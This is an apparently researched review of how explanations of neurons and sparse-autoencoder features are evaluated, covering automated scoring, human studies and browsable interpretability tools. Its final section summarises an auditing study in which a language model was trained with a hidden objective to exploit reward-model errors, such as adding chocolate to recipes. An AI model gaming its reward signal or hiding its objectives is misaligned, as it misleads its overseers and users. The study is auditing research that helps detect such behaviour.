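In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, and to test the descriptions. For each neuron, GPT-4 received passages that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation of every token, and wrote a short description. The test was forward simulation with a language model in place of the human participant. GPT-4, acting as the simulator, received the description and other passages and predicted the activation of each token.

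Write a for a token's real activation, s for the simulated one, and ā and s̄ for their averages over all the test passages. The description's score is the correlation

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for useless ones.

A description can be too broad and still score well. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test passages are "please don't stop now" and "the bus stop closed". The feature's activation is 10 on the first "stop" and 0 on the other seven words. A simulator given only the description "responds to 'stop'" would predict 10 on both, and its predictions would have a correlation of 0.65 with the real activations. If both passages had contained "don't stop", the same description would have scored 1.

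The mistake therefore lowers the score only if the test includes a "stop" that doesn't activate the feature, and the usual test seldom does. Bills and colleagues tested descriptions on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages because random passages rarely activate a neuron, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class. Few random passages contain "stop".

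Even so, the scores were low. In one layer that Atkinson and Feucht cite, the average was 0.147, so the descriptions accounted for about 2% of the variation in activation. OpenAI, where the team worked, announced that over 1,000 neurons, or 0.3% of the total, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8.

### Human-written descriptions and human judgements

Contractors also wrote descriptions for this project, and theirs were better than GPT-4's. People preferred the descriptions with higher simulation scores, which helped rule out the possibility that GPT-4 was passing itself information that people couldn't understand. The simulator did not perform as well as humans.

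These comparisons support using the simulation score as a rough guide to which descriptions people like. They don't show how well a person could predict activations from a description, and by 2020 people's impressions had already proved a poor guide to that.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same GPT-4 descriptions more strictly, requiring a neuron to activate on every text that fits its description and on no other text. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates.

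### Ratings against the strongest examples

According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common way to check a description with people is to show them the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits. This check can miss descriptions that are too broad. If a neuron responds only to dogs, "animals" fits all its strongest examples, and people don't see that cats and horses fail to activate it.

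Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tried to correct this for image models. Mechanical Turk workers saw a description and 15 photographs, and selected the photographs that matched the description. The team then correlated the workers' selections with the neuron's full range of activations, not just the highest ones.

The workers' mistakes were a serious problem, since they were wrong about 13% of the time even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If 50 out of 50,000 photographs showed a lizard, workers with that error rate would correctly select about 44 of them, but would also select about 6,500 photographs without a lizard. Having three workers check every photograph would also cost about $600 per description. The team therefore showed workers mainly the photographs that mattered most for the correlation and combined their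 answers in a way that allowed for errors, which reduced the cost to 72 cents.

Oikarinen and colleagues evaluated 1,000 neuron-description pairs, covering 200 neurons and five ways of producing descriptions. When they used only the human ratings, without an image model, the average correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. Workers' errors and the simple yes-or-no answers both lower these figures, but the descriptions evidently left most of the variation unexplained. Two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. They think this is partly because those methods use only the strongest examples, which makes the descriptions too specific for weaker activations.

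### Does this passage activate the feature?

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute for a language model and is tedious for a person. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced less demanding tests, including detection, in which the scorer predicts only whether the feature activates anywhere in a passage.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, a paper on a new way to train SAEs, print an example. The description states that a feature activates on words for round or circular shapes. The judge, a language model, receives 15 short passages and lists the ones that should activate it. Four of them, paraphrased, are:

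| Passage | Answer suggested by the description |
|---|---|
| A watch has a circular silver bezel | Yes |
| A buried crater has a circular structure | Yes |
| Traders need the right mindset | No |
| The eleventh round of a sports season | Unclear |

The last passage contains the word "round" but no round shape. The description doesn't settle whether the feature follows the word or the meaning.

Six of the 15 passages contain a word such as "round" or "circular". If the feature activates on exactly those six, a judge who always answers "no" is right 60% of the time. Many researchers therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on the others. A judge who always answers "no" has a balanced accuracy of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

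### Three annotators and GPT-5-mini

Jin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge and checked it against three university annotators. For each of 30 features, each annotator studied 15 highlighted passages, wrote a description of what activated the feature, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. This gave 450 predictions per annotator.

The annotators agreed with GPT-5-mini in 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of cases, or 97.3% on average. Chance can't explain this, because if the annotators and the model each answered "yes" to 40% of passages independently, they would agree only 52% of the time.

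GPT-5-mini was right about 92% of the time on features from the two kinds of SAE in this check. If that also holds for these 30 features, the annotators' rate of agreement with GPT-5-mini means their accuracy can differ from the model's by at most 2.7 points, so they were right in roughly 89% to 95% of cases. People can evidently do very well on this task after studying highlighted examples.

The same figures imply that people and the model made many of the same mistakes. If GPT-5-mini was wrong in 8% of cases and an annotator disagreed with it in only 2.7%, both were wrong in at least 5%. In those cases, the feature's examples led both to the wrong prediction.

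Each feature also received a score, the share of its 15 passages that the judge got right. The three annotators' scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86, averaging 0.74. This is lower than one might expect from the 97.3% because most features scored close to 100%, so one different answer, which moves a score by almost 7 points, can change a feature's rank. With 30 features, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.87.

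The study shows that GPT-5-mini can replace people for most single predictions on features like these, which all come from one layer of one model. It is too small to show that GPT-5-mini and people would rank features alike or agree on difficult ones. It also can't support fine comparisons between SAEs, because GPT-5-mini's average scores for four of the five designs that Jin and colleagues compared are within 1.2 points of one another, a smaller gap than its rate of disagreement with the annotators.

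### Choosing between two similar passages

People did much worse when they had only a description and the wrong answer resembled the right one. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, gave three annotators a description of an SAE feature and two passages with similar meanings, one that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it. Each annotator judged 50 features with descriptions from five sources, including the default ones on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE features.

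| Source of the description | Average correct out of 50 | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o-mini) | 31.00 | 62% | 24% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 63% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 | 75% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 | 81% | 63% |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 87% | 75% |

Activation Oracles and SAEExplainer are language models that take a feature's direction as input and describe it in words. To train SAEExplainer, the team had a language model write texts that fit each candidate description, measured whether those texts activated the feature, and rewarded the descriptions whose texts did.

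For example, Neuronpedia's default description of one feature mentions coding syntax and web development, but a text about HTML buttons written to fit that description did not activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's description names the programming language Dart and one of its libraries, and a text written from it activated the feature strongly. The default description does cover Dart code, but it is far too broad.

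The 25-point gap between the best and worst descriptions is large even for a study with only three annotators. The 6-point gap between SAEExplainer and Claude could be due to chance, because it would have a standard error of about 4 points if all 150 answers per source were independent.

He and colleagues did not test anyone without a description. Guessing would give 25 out of 50, but people might do slightly better if the activating passages tend to be more distinctive. In that case, the default descriptions helped even less than the table suggests.

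The annotators in *C2R*, who were right about nine times in ten, probably did better for two reasons. They studied 15 examples themselves instead of relying on somebody else's summary. Their non-activating passages also seem to have been easier, since most of those in the printed example have nothing to do with round shapes. Zimmermann and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2023, when people's scores fell sharply with less extreme query images.

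### Finding the passage that does not belong

A person may recognize what passages have in common without being able to put it into words, so *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removes the description from the test. Participants see five passages of 32 tokens each, four of which activate the same feature, and try to pick the one that doesn't, called the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

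The participants were the two researchers. On 56 features from SmolLM2, a small language model, their accuracy averaged 65%, which is 56% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven.

The four activating passages always came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. Human accuracy was 78% in the highest tenth and fell for weaker activations. For the clearest features, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the lowest tenths, so weak activations are not always noise. But this task was easier than the harder ones from 2023, because participants saw other passages with similarly weak activations instead of the strongest ones.

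Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores for the 56 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. It scored somewhat lower than the humans on most features. Detection scores, which depend on a written description, correlated with the human scores at only 0.50, so they are a rather weak guide to whether a person can see what a feature's examples share. A measure of text similarity did no better, at 0.48, although the corresponding measure for images had worked well.

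The highlighting may have made the task easier. In the activating passages, it marked the tokens that activate the feature, but in the intruder it marked tokens chosen at random. Someone could pick the passage whose highlighted words seemed arbitrary without knowing what connected the others. The results also come from only two people, both experts who had designed the task. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes tests with 42 outsiders recruited through Prolific, including a similar one in which they looked for the odd one out among four highlighted texts.

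### Texts that should activate a feature but do not

All these tests take their activating passages from texts on which the feature is known to be active, so they can't show how often it fails to activate on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on such texts. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples of a feature, had the model write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature.

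Most features did well, but some with high scores on the usual automated test did not. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on that test, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those 82 activated on a fifth or fewer.

To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, the team asked human annotators, who were not told where each text came from, to compare them with the original examples. The annotators rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. A person who understood the examples perfectly would therefore have wrongly predicted an activation for most of the 62 texts.

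Feature absorption is one known cause. SAE training rewards using few features, so a general feature may not activate on inputs that a more specific feature already represents. Jin and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not activate on "short" or "small" because those words have features of their own. No description based on the activating examples would reveal these exceptions, because the examples don't include them.

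The 6% may not be typical of features in general. Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 features from one very large SAE and kept 2,061, excluding those that rarely activate or that don't activate on shortened versions of their examples. They also found that sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger.

### Good scores without reading the description

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026) examined what automated scores measure and found that simple rules can beat language models without using the description.

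The clearest case involves fuzzing, a variant of detection in which a language model sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the description. Neuronpedia's stored tests for one SAE use passages of 17 tokens, cut so that the strongest activation usually falls on the ninth. That token is almost always marked in activating passages and hardly ever in the others. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models used as judges.

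Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and had to infer which version the site had used. A second rule, which only counts the marks and depends less on that inference, reaches 0.969.

The data from Bills and colleagues have a similar flaw. Each neuron's file lists the five most activating passages first. A rule that predicts activity on every token of those five passages and none elsewhere scores 0.227 on average over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulator, which was given the descriptions, scored 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this shortcut. But a simulator can score 0.2 just by knowing which passages activate the neuron most, without predicting which tokens within them do.

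Chen did not find that the language models used the position of the marks as a shortcut. In the few cases where the position pointed to the wrong answer, the models seldom chose that answer. Chen also used Jev, a commercial model, to rescore 49 features on passages cut at random positions. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.73, so the shortcut may distort the level of the scores more than the order of the features.

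On the new passages, Jev's average score was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features, so the score came from the descriptions and not from how the test was built.

None of the five studies that tested people (Oikarinen et al., Jin et al., He et al., Tian et al., and Paulo and Belrose) compares people with and without the explanation. He et al. come closest by comparing good descriptions with bad ones. They could have measured the baseline with little extra work by giving some annotators the description of a different feature.

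### Predicting the effect of steering

The tests so far concern what activates a feature, not what the feature does to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the model capitalise the next word or help it count sentences. "Full stops" is a correct description in both cases, but a reader couldn't use it to predict what would happen if the neuron were more active.

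Bills and colleagues had a test for this, too. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions of the next token moved from normal. Call this distance D_sim, and let D_mean be the distance when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. The score is

1 − D_sim/D_mean

so it equals 1 if the simulated activations work as well as the real ones and 0 if they're no better than a constant. The test was expensive, and the team mostly relied on the correlation instead.

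With SAE features, researchers more often use steering, raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model writes. He et al. amplified a feature and two random ones, then had a language model judge pick which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the feature's description. Across six layers from three models, the judge was right for 33% to 69% of features with Neuronpedia's default descriptions and for 38% to 77% with SAEExplainer's, compared with 33% for random guessing. The judge chose among texts it could already see, which is easier than predicting what the model will write.

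A description based on strongly activating passages may also describe when a feature is active rather than what it causes, according to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026). The paper also argues that researchers often check such descriptions by steering one feature at a single strength. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) says that, as far as its authors know, earlier work offered no way to predict which features can be steered reliably and with few side effects.

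No published study seems to have asked people to predict what steering a feature will do. Such a study would be the closest equivalent in language models to the covered-patch experiment of 2021. Participants could read a description of a feature and a prompt, then choose which of two continuations the model generated with that feature amplified. A control group would make the same choice after reading the description of a different feature.

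## What people learn from browsable interpretability tools (2020 to 2026)

Anyone with a web browser can look at the kinds of explanation these experiments tested. OpenAI Microscope, which opened in 2020, had a page for each unit of several vision networks, with a feature visualization and the dataset examples that activated the unit most. Neuronpedia has similar pages for the SAE features of language models, each with a short description and highlighted passages. Visitors can type their own text to see whether a feature activates, or use the feature to steer the model, as Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) note in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. Neuronpedia's circuit explorer takes a prompt and draws a graph of the features that contributed to the model's next word, with lines showing the estimated influence of one feature on another. For one day in May 2024,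 Anthropic let the public chat with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up so far that the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

A clear feature page may lead visitors to think they understand the model better than they do. Suppose the page describes a feature as "nuclear weapons" and every passage on it mentions a bomb or a warhead. A visitor can then recognize the texts that activate the feature most, but may not know how it responds to ordinary texts, what would happen if someone increased its activation, or how it combines with thousands of other features to produce the model's output.

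### From the strongest examples to ordinary ones

People are good at recognizing strong examples. In 2020, lay participants did about as well as experts, and the annotators in *C2R* were correct about 90% of the time after studying 15 passages. These results should apply fairly well to a page of top examples if visitors study it as carefully as paid participants would.

Ordinary inputs are much harder for people, and accuracy fell sharply in a 2023 study when the query images were less extreme. Kerrigan and colleagues show the same problem in text with SAEfarer, their tool for browsing the SAE features of a model that sorts news articles into four topics. One feature's strongest activations are all on words for nuclear weapons, but its weaker ones are on words such as "troops", "threat" and "operation" in articles about international conflict in general. Another feature seems to be about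 the Space Shuttle, but it also activates weakly on "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space.

SAEfarer shows the strongest activations unless the user asks for a lower range. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would have no reason to expect the first feature to activate on a report about troop movements.

Testing a feature on new text can correct a wrong impression of it. *ConceptViz* (2025), which describes another tool for exploring SAE features, gives the example of a user investigating superheroes. One feature looked relevant, but the user's own tests showed that it activated on entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter and not on traditional heroes such as Hercules.

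SAEfarer shows only a few tokens on either side of the activating word, but the activation may depend on earlier parts of the article. A user who copies the displayed snippet into the test box may therefore get a different result and wrongly conclude that the feature is unreliable.

Predicting activations also takes much longer than browsing. Participants in the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues took 25 minutes on average for two features. The team excluded people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, so the moderate correlations it reported come from people who had formed a fairly definite idea of at least one feature. Someone who reads a page for half a minute would probably do worse.

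### Turning a feature up or down

The covered-patch experiment of 2021 is still the best evidence on whether people can predict the effect of an intervention, and reference images gave its participants only about a fifth of the possible improvement. There seems to be no comparable test of whether people can predict the effects of steering. Golden Gate Claude wasn't one, because its users knew which feature Anthropic had turned up and saw the effect immediately. Anthropic had also picked a feature whose effect was easy to recognize.

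In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) give some reasons to expect that people would find this difficult. They studied how a chatbot based on Llama 2 represents its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. For each attribute they trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of the model's activations that indicate, for example, whether the user is probably a woman. A probe's weights also give a direction in activation space, so the team could shift the activations in that direction and check whether the chatbot's answers changed accordingly.

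The team trained two sets of probes on activations from different places in the conversation. The first set was slightly better at detecting the attributes, with accuracies of 94% to 98% compared with 91% to 96%, but the second was better at changing the chatbot's answers. When the team steered with the second set, a language model could match the answers to the attributes for 117 of 120 questions, compared with 105 for the first set.

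A correct label may also fail to prepare people for the effect of changing what it describes. When someone asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the team set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A person who knew what the team had changed might have expected cheaper suggestions, but probably not a false statement about flights. The team didn't ask anyone to predict the effect beforehand, so it is unknown how often people would be surprised.

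### Predicting the output of a text classifier

To predict a model's output, a person needs to know how all its parts work together. The most careful experiments on such predictions tested explanations of single decisions rather than feature pages, but they are still useful here because they measured what people could predict with and without the explanations.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two small neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

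In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 inputs with the network's predictions, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the network's prediction for it, and an edited version of the input, then predicted the network's output for the edited version. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

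The team chose the inputs so that the network was wrong on half of them. Otherwise, people could have done well just by judging whether a review was positive. The explanation also never covered the input participants had to make a prediction about, so it couldn't reveal the answer.

The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME lists and weights the words or facts that seem to have influenced a decision most. Anchor gives a rule, for example that the model will probably make the same prediction whenever a certain word is present. The prototype method shows a similar example from the training data. The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction changes. The fifth combines the other four.

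The table shows the average accuracy without explanations and the change in percentage points with each kind of explanation. The top two rows and the bottom two rows split the same answers in different ways.

| Answers | Without explanations | LIME | Anchor | Prototype | Decision boundary | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 | +1.7 | +3.7 | −1.9 | +3.8 |
| Personal records | 70.7% | +11.3 | +5.0 | +1.7 | +5.3 | +0.3 |
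| Forward simulation | 69.7% | +5.7 | +0.9 | −2.6 | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 63.1% | +5.3 | +5.7 | +9.5 | +2.5 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on personal records (p = .014) and the prototype method in counterfactual simulation (p = .032). They provided about 38% and 26% of the possible improvement over the average baselines. With 20 comparisons, one significant result would be likely by chance alone, so even these two are uncertain. But most of the margins of error are between 8 and 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of five points.

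One of the team's examples shows how a true explanation can fail to help. The network classified a review as positive, and Anchor identified the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited version had "teary" instead and two other changes, and the network classified it as negative. After seeing explanations of various kinds, participants gave only 7 correct answers out of 13. The Anchor rule described what happens when "bittersweet" is present, but not what happens when it is absent. Feature visualizations have the same limitation.

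Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the network had made its decision. These ratings did not predict whether participants answered the counterfactual question correctly. For film reviews, accuracy with explanations rated 5 was somewhere between 2.9 points lower and 5.2 points higher than with explanations rated 4. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, but they improved accuracy on personal records by only 0.3 points.

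### Predicting the output of an image classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) later ran a much larger study with photographs, recruiting 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk. They tested attribution maps, which are heatmaps that mark the parts of a photograph that mattered most for the network's decision.

In each of three rounds, participants saw five photographs with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Some saw an attribution map, made by one of six methods, with each of the five photographs. Another group saw no map. A third saw a map of the parts that stand out to the eye, made without using the network. Nobody saw a map while making predictions.

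Each person took part in only one condition, so practice in one condition could not improve their answers in another. Colin and colleagues point out that this may happen when the same people always answer first without explanations and then with them, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

In the first of the three tasks, the network was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which most people can't do. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the first and third tasks, the network was wrong in half the examples, so recognizing the animals didn't help people predict its answers.

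The accuracies in this table are averages over the three rounds.

| Task | No map | Map made without the network | Best of six methods | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% | 54% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% | 40% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 0% |

Picking the best of six methods makes the maps look somewhat better than they are, but three methods were significantly better than no map for huskies, and three were for leaves. None were significantly better for foxes. The most useful method also varied by task, with Grad-CAM ranking first for huskies and last for foxes.

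The husky result is a strong point in favour of explanations. Lay people who saw 15 photographs with heatmaps learned that the network relied on the background, and they could then predict its mistakes. This worked because one simple rule governed most of the network's behaviour, and the heatmaps happened to reveal it.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed for foxes because they show where the important part of a photograph is, but not which of its properties matter. If the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network depends on their size, shape or colour. In support of this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. The usual measure of how accurately a map reflects the network's decision did not predict how useful the map was.

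Feature pages might overcome this limitation, since they are meant to show what a feature responds to. The team says its procedure would also work with feature visualizations, but nobody seems to have used it to test whether a set of feature pages helps lay people predict a model's output.

The closest study using SAE features is probably *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The researchers trained language models to play against one another and used SAEs, among other methods, to produce hypotheses about how the models' behaviour changed during training. They showed 32 volunteers pairs of passages, one from early and one from late in training, and asked which was which. The volunteers judged the same pairs with and without a hypothesis.

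Some hypotheses made people less accurate. Accuracy fell by 28% with the hypothesis that the models' use of foreign languages in diplomacy had changed. Several of the pairs contained no foreign language, because the feature behind the hypothesis rarely activates. Only one of the hypotheses written by a language model helped. It was that the models focused increasingly on opposing Germany, and it raised accuracy by 41%. These figures are rough, because there were only 277 answers for 18 hypotheses, or about 15 for each. They do show that a feature can be real and clearly described but useless for judging a particular passage, because it isn't active there.

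Researchers have also begun to use language models instead of people to test whether explanations help predict outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanation, in which case their success is weak evidence of how much it would help a person.

### Knowing where one's understanding stops

Someone who browses an interpretability tool and still can't predict the model's output isn't necessarily worse off, as long as they know they can't. But people often overestimate how well they understand things, a tendency that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

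*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which participants learned a 1-to-7 scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the thing works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding lower than they had at first. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

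One of the causes Rozenblit and Keil proposed is that people who can name the parts of a complex system often assume they know how it works. This seems especially relevant to feature browsers, which provide thousands of names. A visitor who sees features labelled "nuclear weapons" and "Golden Gate Bridge" may easily feel that they understand the model.

The drop in ratings may occur because explaining something makes people more modest in general, rather than because they have discovered particular gaps in their knowledge. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that trying to explain how a zipper works also made people lower their ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms. A better test compares what people think they know with what they can do.

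In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), participants imagined lending money through a website where a model used seven facts about each borrower to predict how likely they were to default. A table of 16 loan requests explained the predictions by shading each fact red if it had raised the predicted risk and blue if it had lowered it. Participants could load more requests or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

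The team ran the study with 40 people supervised over video calls and 107 who took part online unsupervised. About two thirds said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Everyone rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the facts.

| When participants rated themselves | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | | 4.33 |
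| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the model better, but they had learned less than they thought. They answered 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly, compared with 1.87 for guessing, which is 13% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The supervised group got 2.85 right, or 16% of the way. The questions were hard, since most asked for the predicted risk to within a fifth of the scale. Participants had still learned something, because their wrong answers were closer to the truth than random ones would have been.

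Taking the test did little to change their ratings. The online participants lowered theirs substantially only after they saw the results, to well below what they had given before seeing any explanation. Writing down how the model works made the supervised participants more modest but had no significant effect on the online participants. The online participants had also spent less time exploring (about 4 minutes instead of 10), scored lower on the test and felt more confident in their answers. Visitors to a public website are probably more like them than like the supervised group.

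Chromik and colleagues didn't test anyone who had seen only the predictions. Most people would guess that a borrower with a bad credit history is risky, so participants may have answered some questions correctly without using the explanations. The study also used a simple model of loan data. The illusion could be weaker or stronger for features of a language model, but no one seems to have measured it there. However, participants in the 2026 study of six vision models were most confident about DINOv2's features, which they were worst at locating. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of mechanistic interpretability.

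These results suggest that websites where visitors can test a feature on their own text could add a simple safeguard by asking visitors to predict the activation before they see it. Visitors would then get the kind of feedback that made Chromik and colleagues' participants revise their opinion. Seeing the result without predicting it is less useful, because people can easily believe afterwards that they had expected it.

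### User studies of the tools

Researchers who build interpretability tools usually test them on people with relevant training and ask whether the tools are easy to use. In a typical study, of SAEfarer, five PhD students who worked on interpretability received a tutorial, explored the features of the news classifier for 30 minutes and gave feedback. They rated the tool's usability at 79 out of 100 on average, which counts as "good". The study had no control group and didn't measure how well the students could predict the classifier's behaviour.

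Participants' comments are more informative than the score. Some found features they couldn't interpret or whose activations they couldn't reproduce, and one said that the quality of the SAE would limit the tool's usefulness. Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that users need better ways to check whether they have understood a feature. They also warn that their lists of features related to the classifier's mistakes show only correlations.

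The evaluation of ConceptViz involved 12 computer science students who had done research on language models. In the study for *Semantic Regexes* (2025), 24 AI experts interpreted 12 features in a test of how a description's format affects how people understand it. Both studies provide little evidence about what a lay visitor would learn.

Chen and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use with TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard based on their probes. The dashboard shows what the model seems to have inferred about the user, with a confidence for each attribute, and lets the user change those inferences. The 19 participants asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Most had a background in science or technology and nine had doctorates, so they weren't typical of the public either.

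After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time. Participants liked it, and rated their desire to see what the model had inferred at 6.11 out of 7 on average. Nearly half of them found biased behaviour by changing the settings. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, and when he lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Several women noticed that the chatbot gave more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

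Participants didn't have to predict any of this, so the study can't show whether they understood the chatbot better afterwards. Ten of the 19 linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its inferences about them were accurate, but a chatbot that correctly infers that a user is a woman in her twenties may still give her bad advice.

In an experiment in *Neural Transparency* (2025), eighty people designed a chatbot by writing its instructions. Half of them also saw a display of personality traits based on the model's activations, and the rest served as a control group. Those who saw the display trusted their chatbot more, rating it 5.60 on average compared with 5.13 in the control group (p = .042). The researchers' analysis suggests that this wasn't because people felt better able to predict the chatbot's behaviour. Seeing some of the model's inner workings may have reassured them.

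*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) found that showing people a chatbot's activations improved their judgement of how its behaviour drifted. Participants read the chatbot's instructions, rated on six scales how they expected it to behave, chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again. Nobody saw the activations in the first session, so the researchers could account for how good each person already was at the task. In the second session, some participants saw them.

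This study comes closest to showing that information about a model's internals can help people anticipate what it will do. But participants could see the display while making their first ratings, so they might have read some of the answers off it. Hase and Bansal, and Colin and colleagues, designed their experiments to prevent this. People can read answers off a display without learning how the model works. That may be enough for a dashboard that is always visible, but not for a website that people visit and then leave.

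No published experiment appears to have tested what lay people learn from a public feature browser such as Neuronpedia or OpenAI Microscope. It would be fairly easy to have one group browse a model's features while another reads ordinary examples of its outputs for the same length of time, and then ask both groups to predict how the model would respond to new prompts.

### Uses in teaching and expert research

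Even without such a test, the tools may be useful for purposes such as teaching. *PatchLens* (2026) presents a website that lets people without a background in machine learning try out two research methods on language models. The logit lens shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Activation patching replaces some of the activations with those from a different prompt and shows how the output changes. In an experiment with 61 non-experts, the paper compares the site with Transformer Explainer, an interactive introduction to the kind of network behind language models. Earlier research had found that Transformer Explainer improved non-experts' understanding of the network's components.

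Knowing what a model's components are is a reasonable goal for a lesson, but it is quite different from predicting what a particular model will do. Unlike static pages of examples, PatchLens also lets people intervene themselves. Someone who replaces an activation and sees that the answer stays the same learns that the original activation wasn't essential in that case, at least by itself.

Researchers can use a browser to generate hypotheses quickly. A feature that is often active when a classifier makes mistakes is worth investigating, even if it later turns out not to be the cause. While playing with the controls, TalkTuner's users discovered some biases that Chen and colleagues hadn't anticipated. Users can find such problems without understanding the whole model, because anyone can check how the answer changed.

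In the best-known demonstration with experts, Marks and colleagues (2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*) trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scores answers during training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. Their methods included examining SAE features, searching the training data and provoking the model into revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find the objective.

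This shows that experts can use features as part of a successful investigation, but the successful teams also had the training data, so it's unclear how much the features contributed. There were also only four teams. If exactly one was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, such as bad luck or less experience, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The researchers could also follow up a suspicious feature with other methods, which a visitor reading the same feature page usually can't do.
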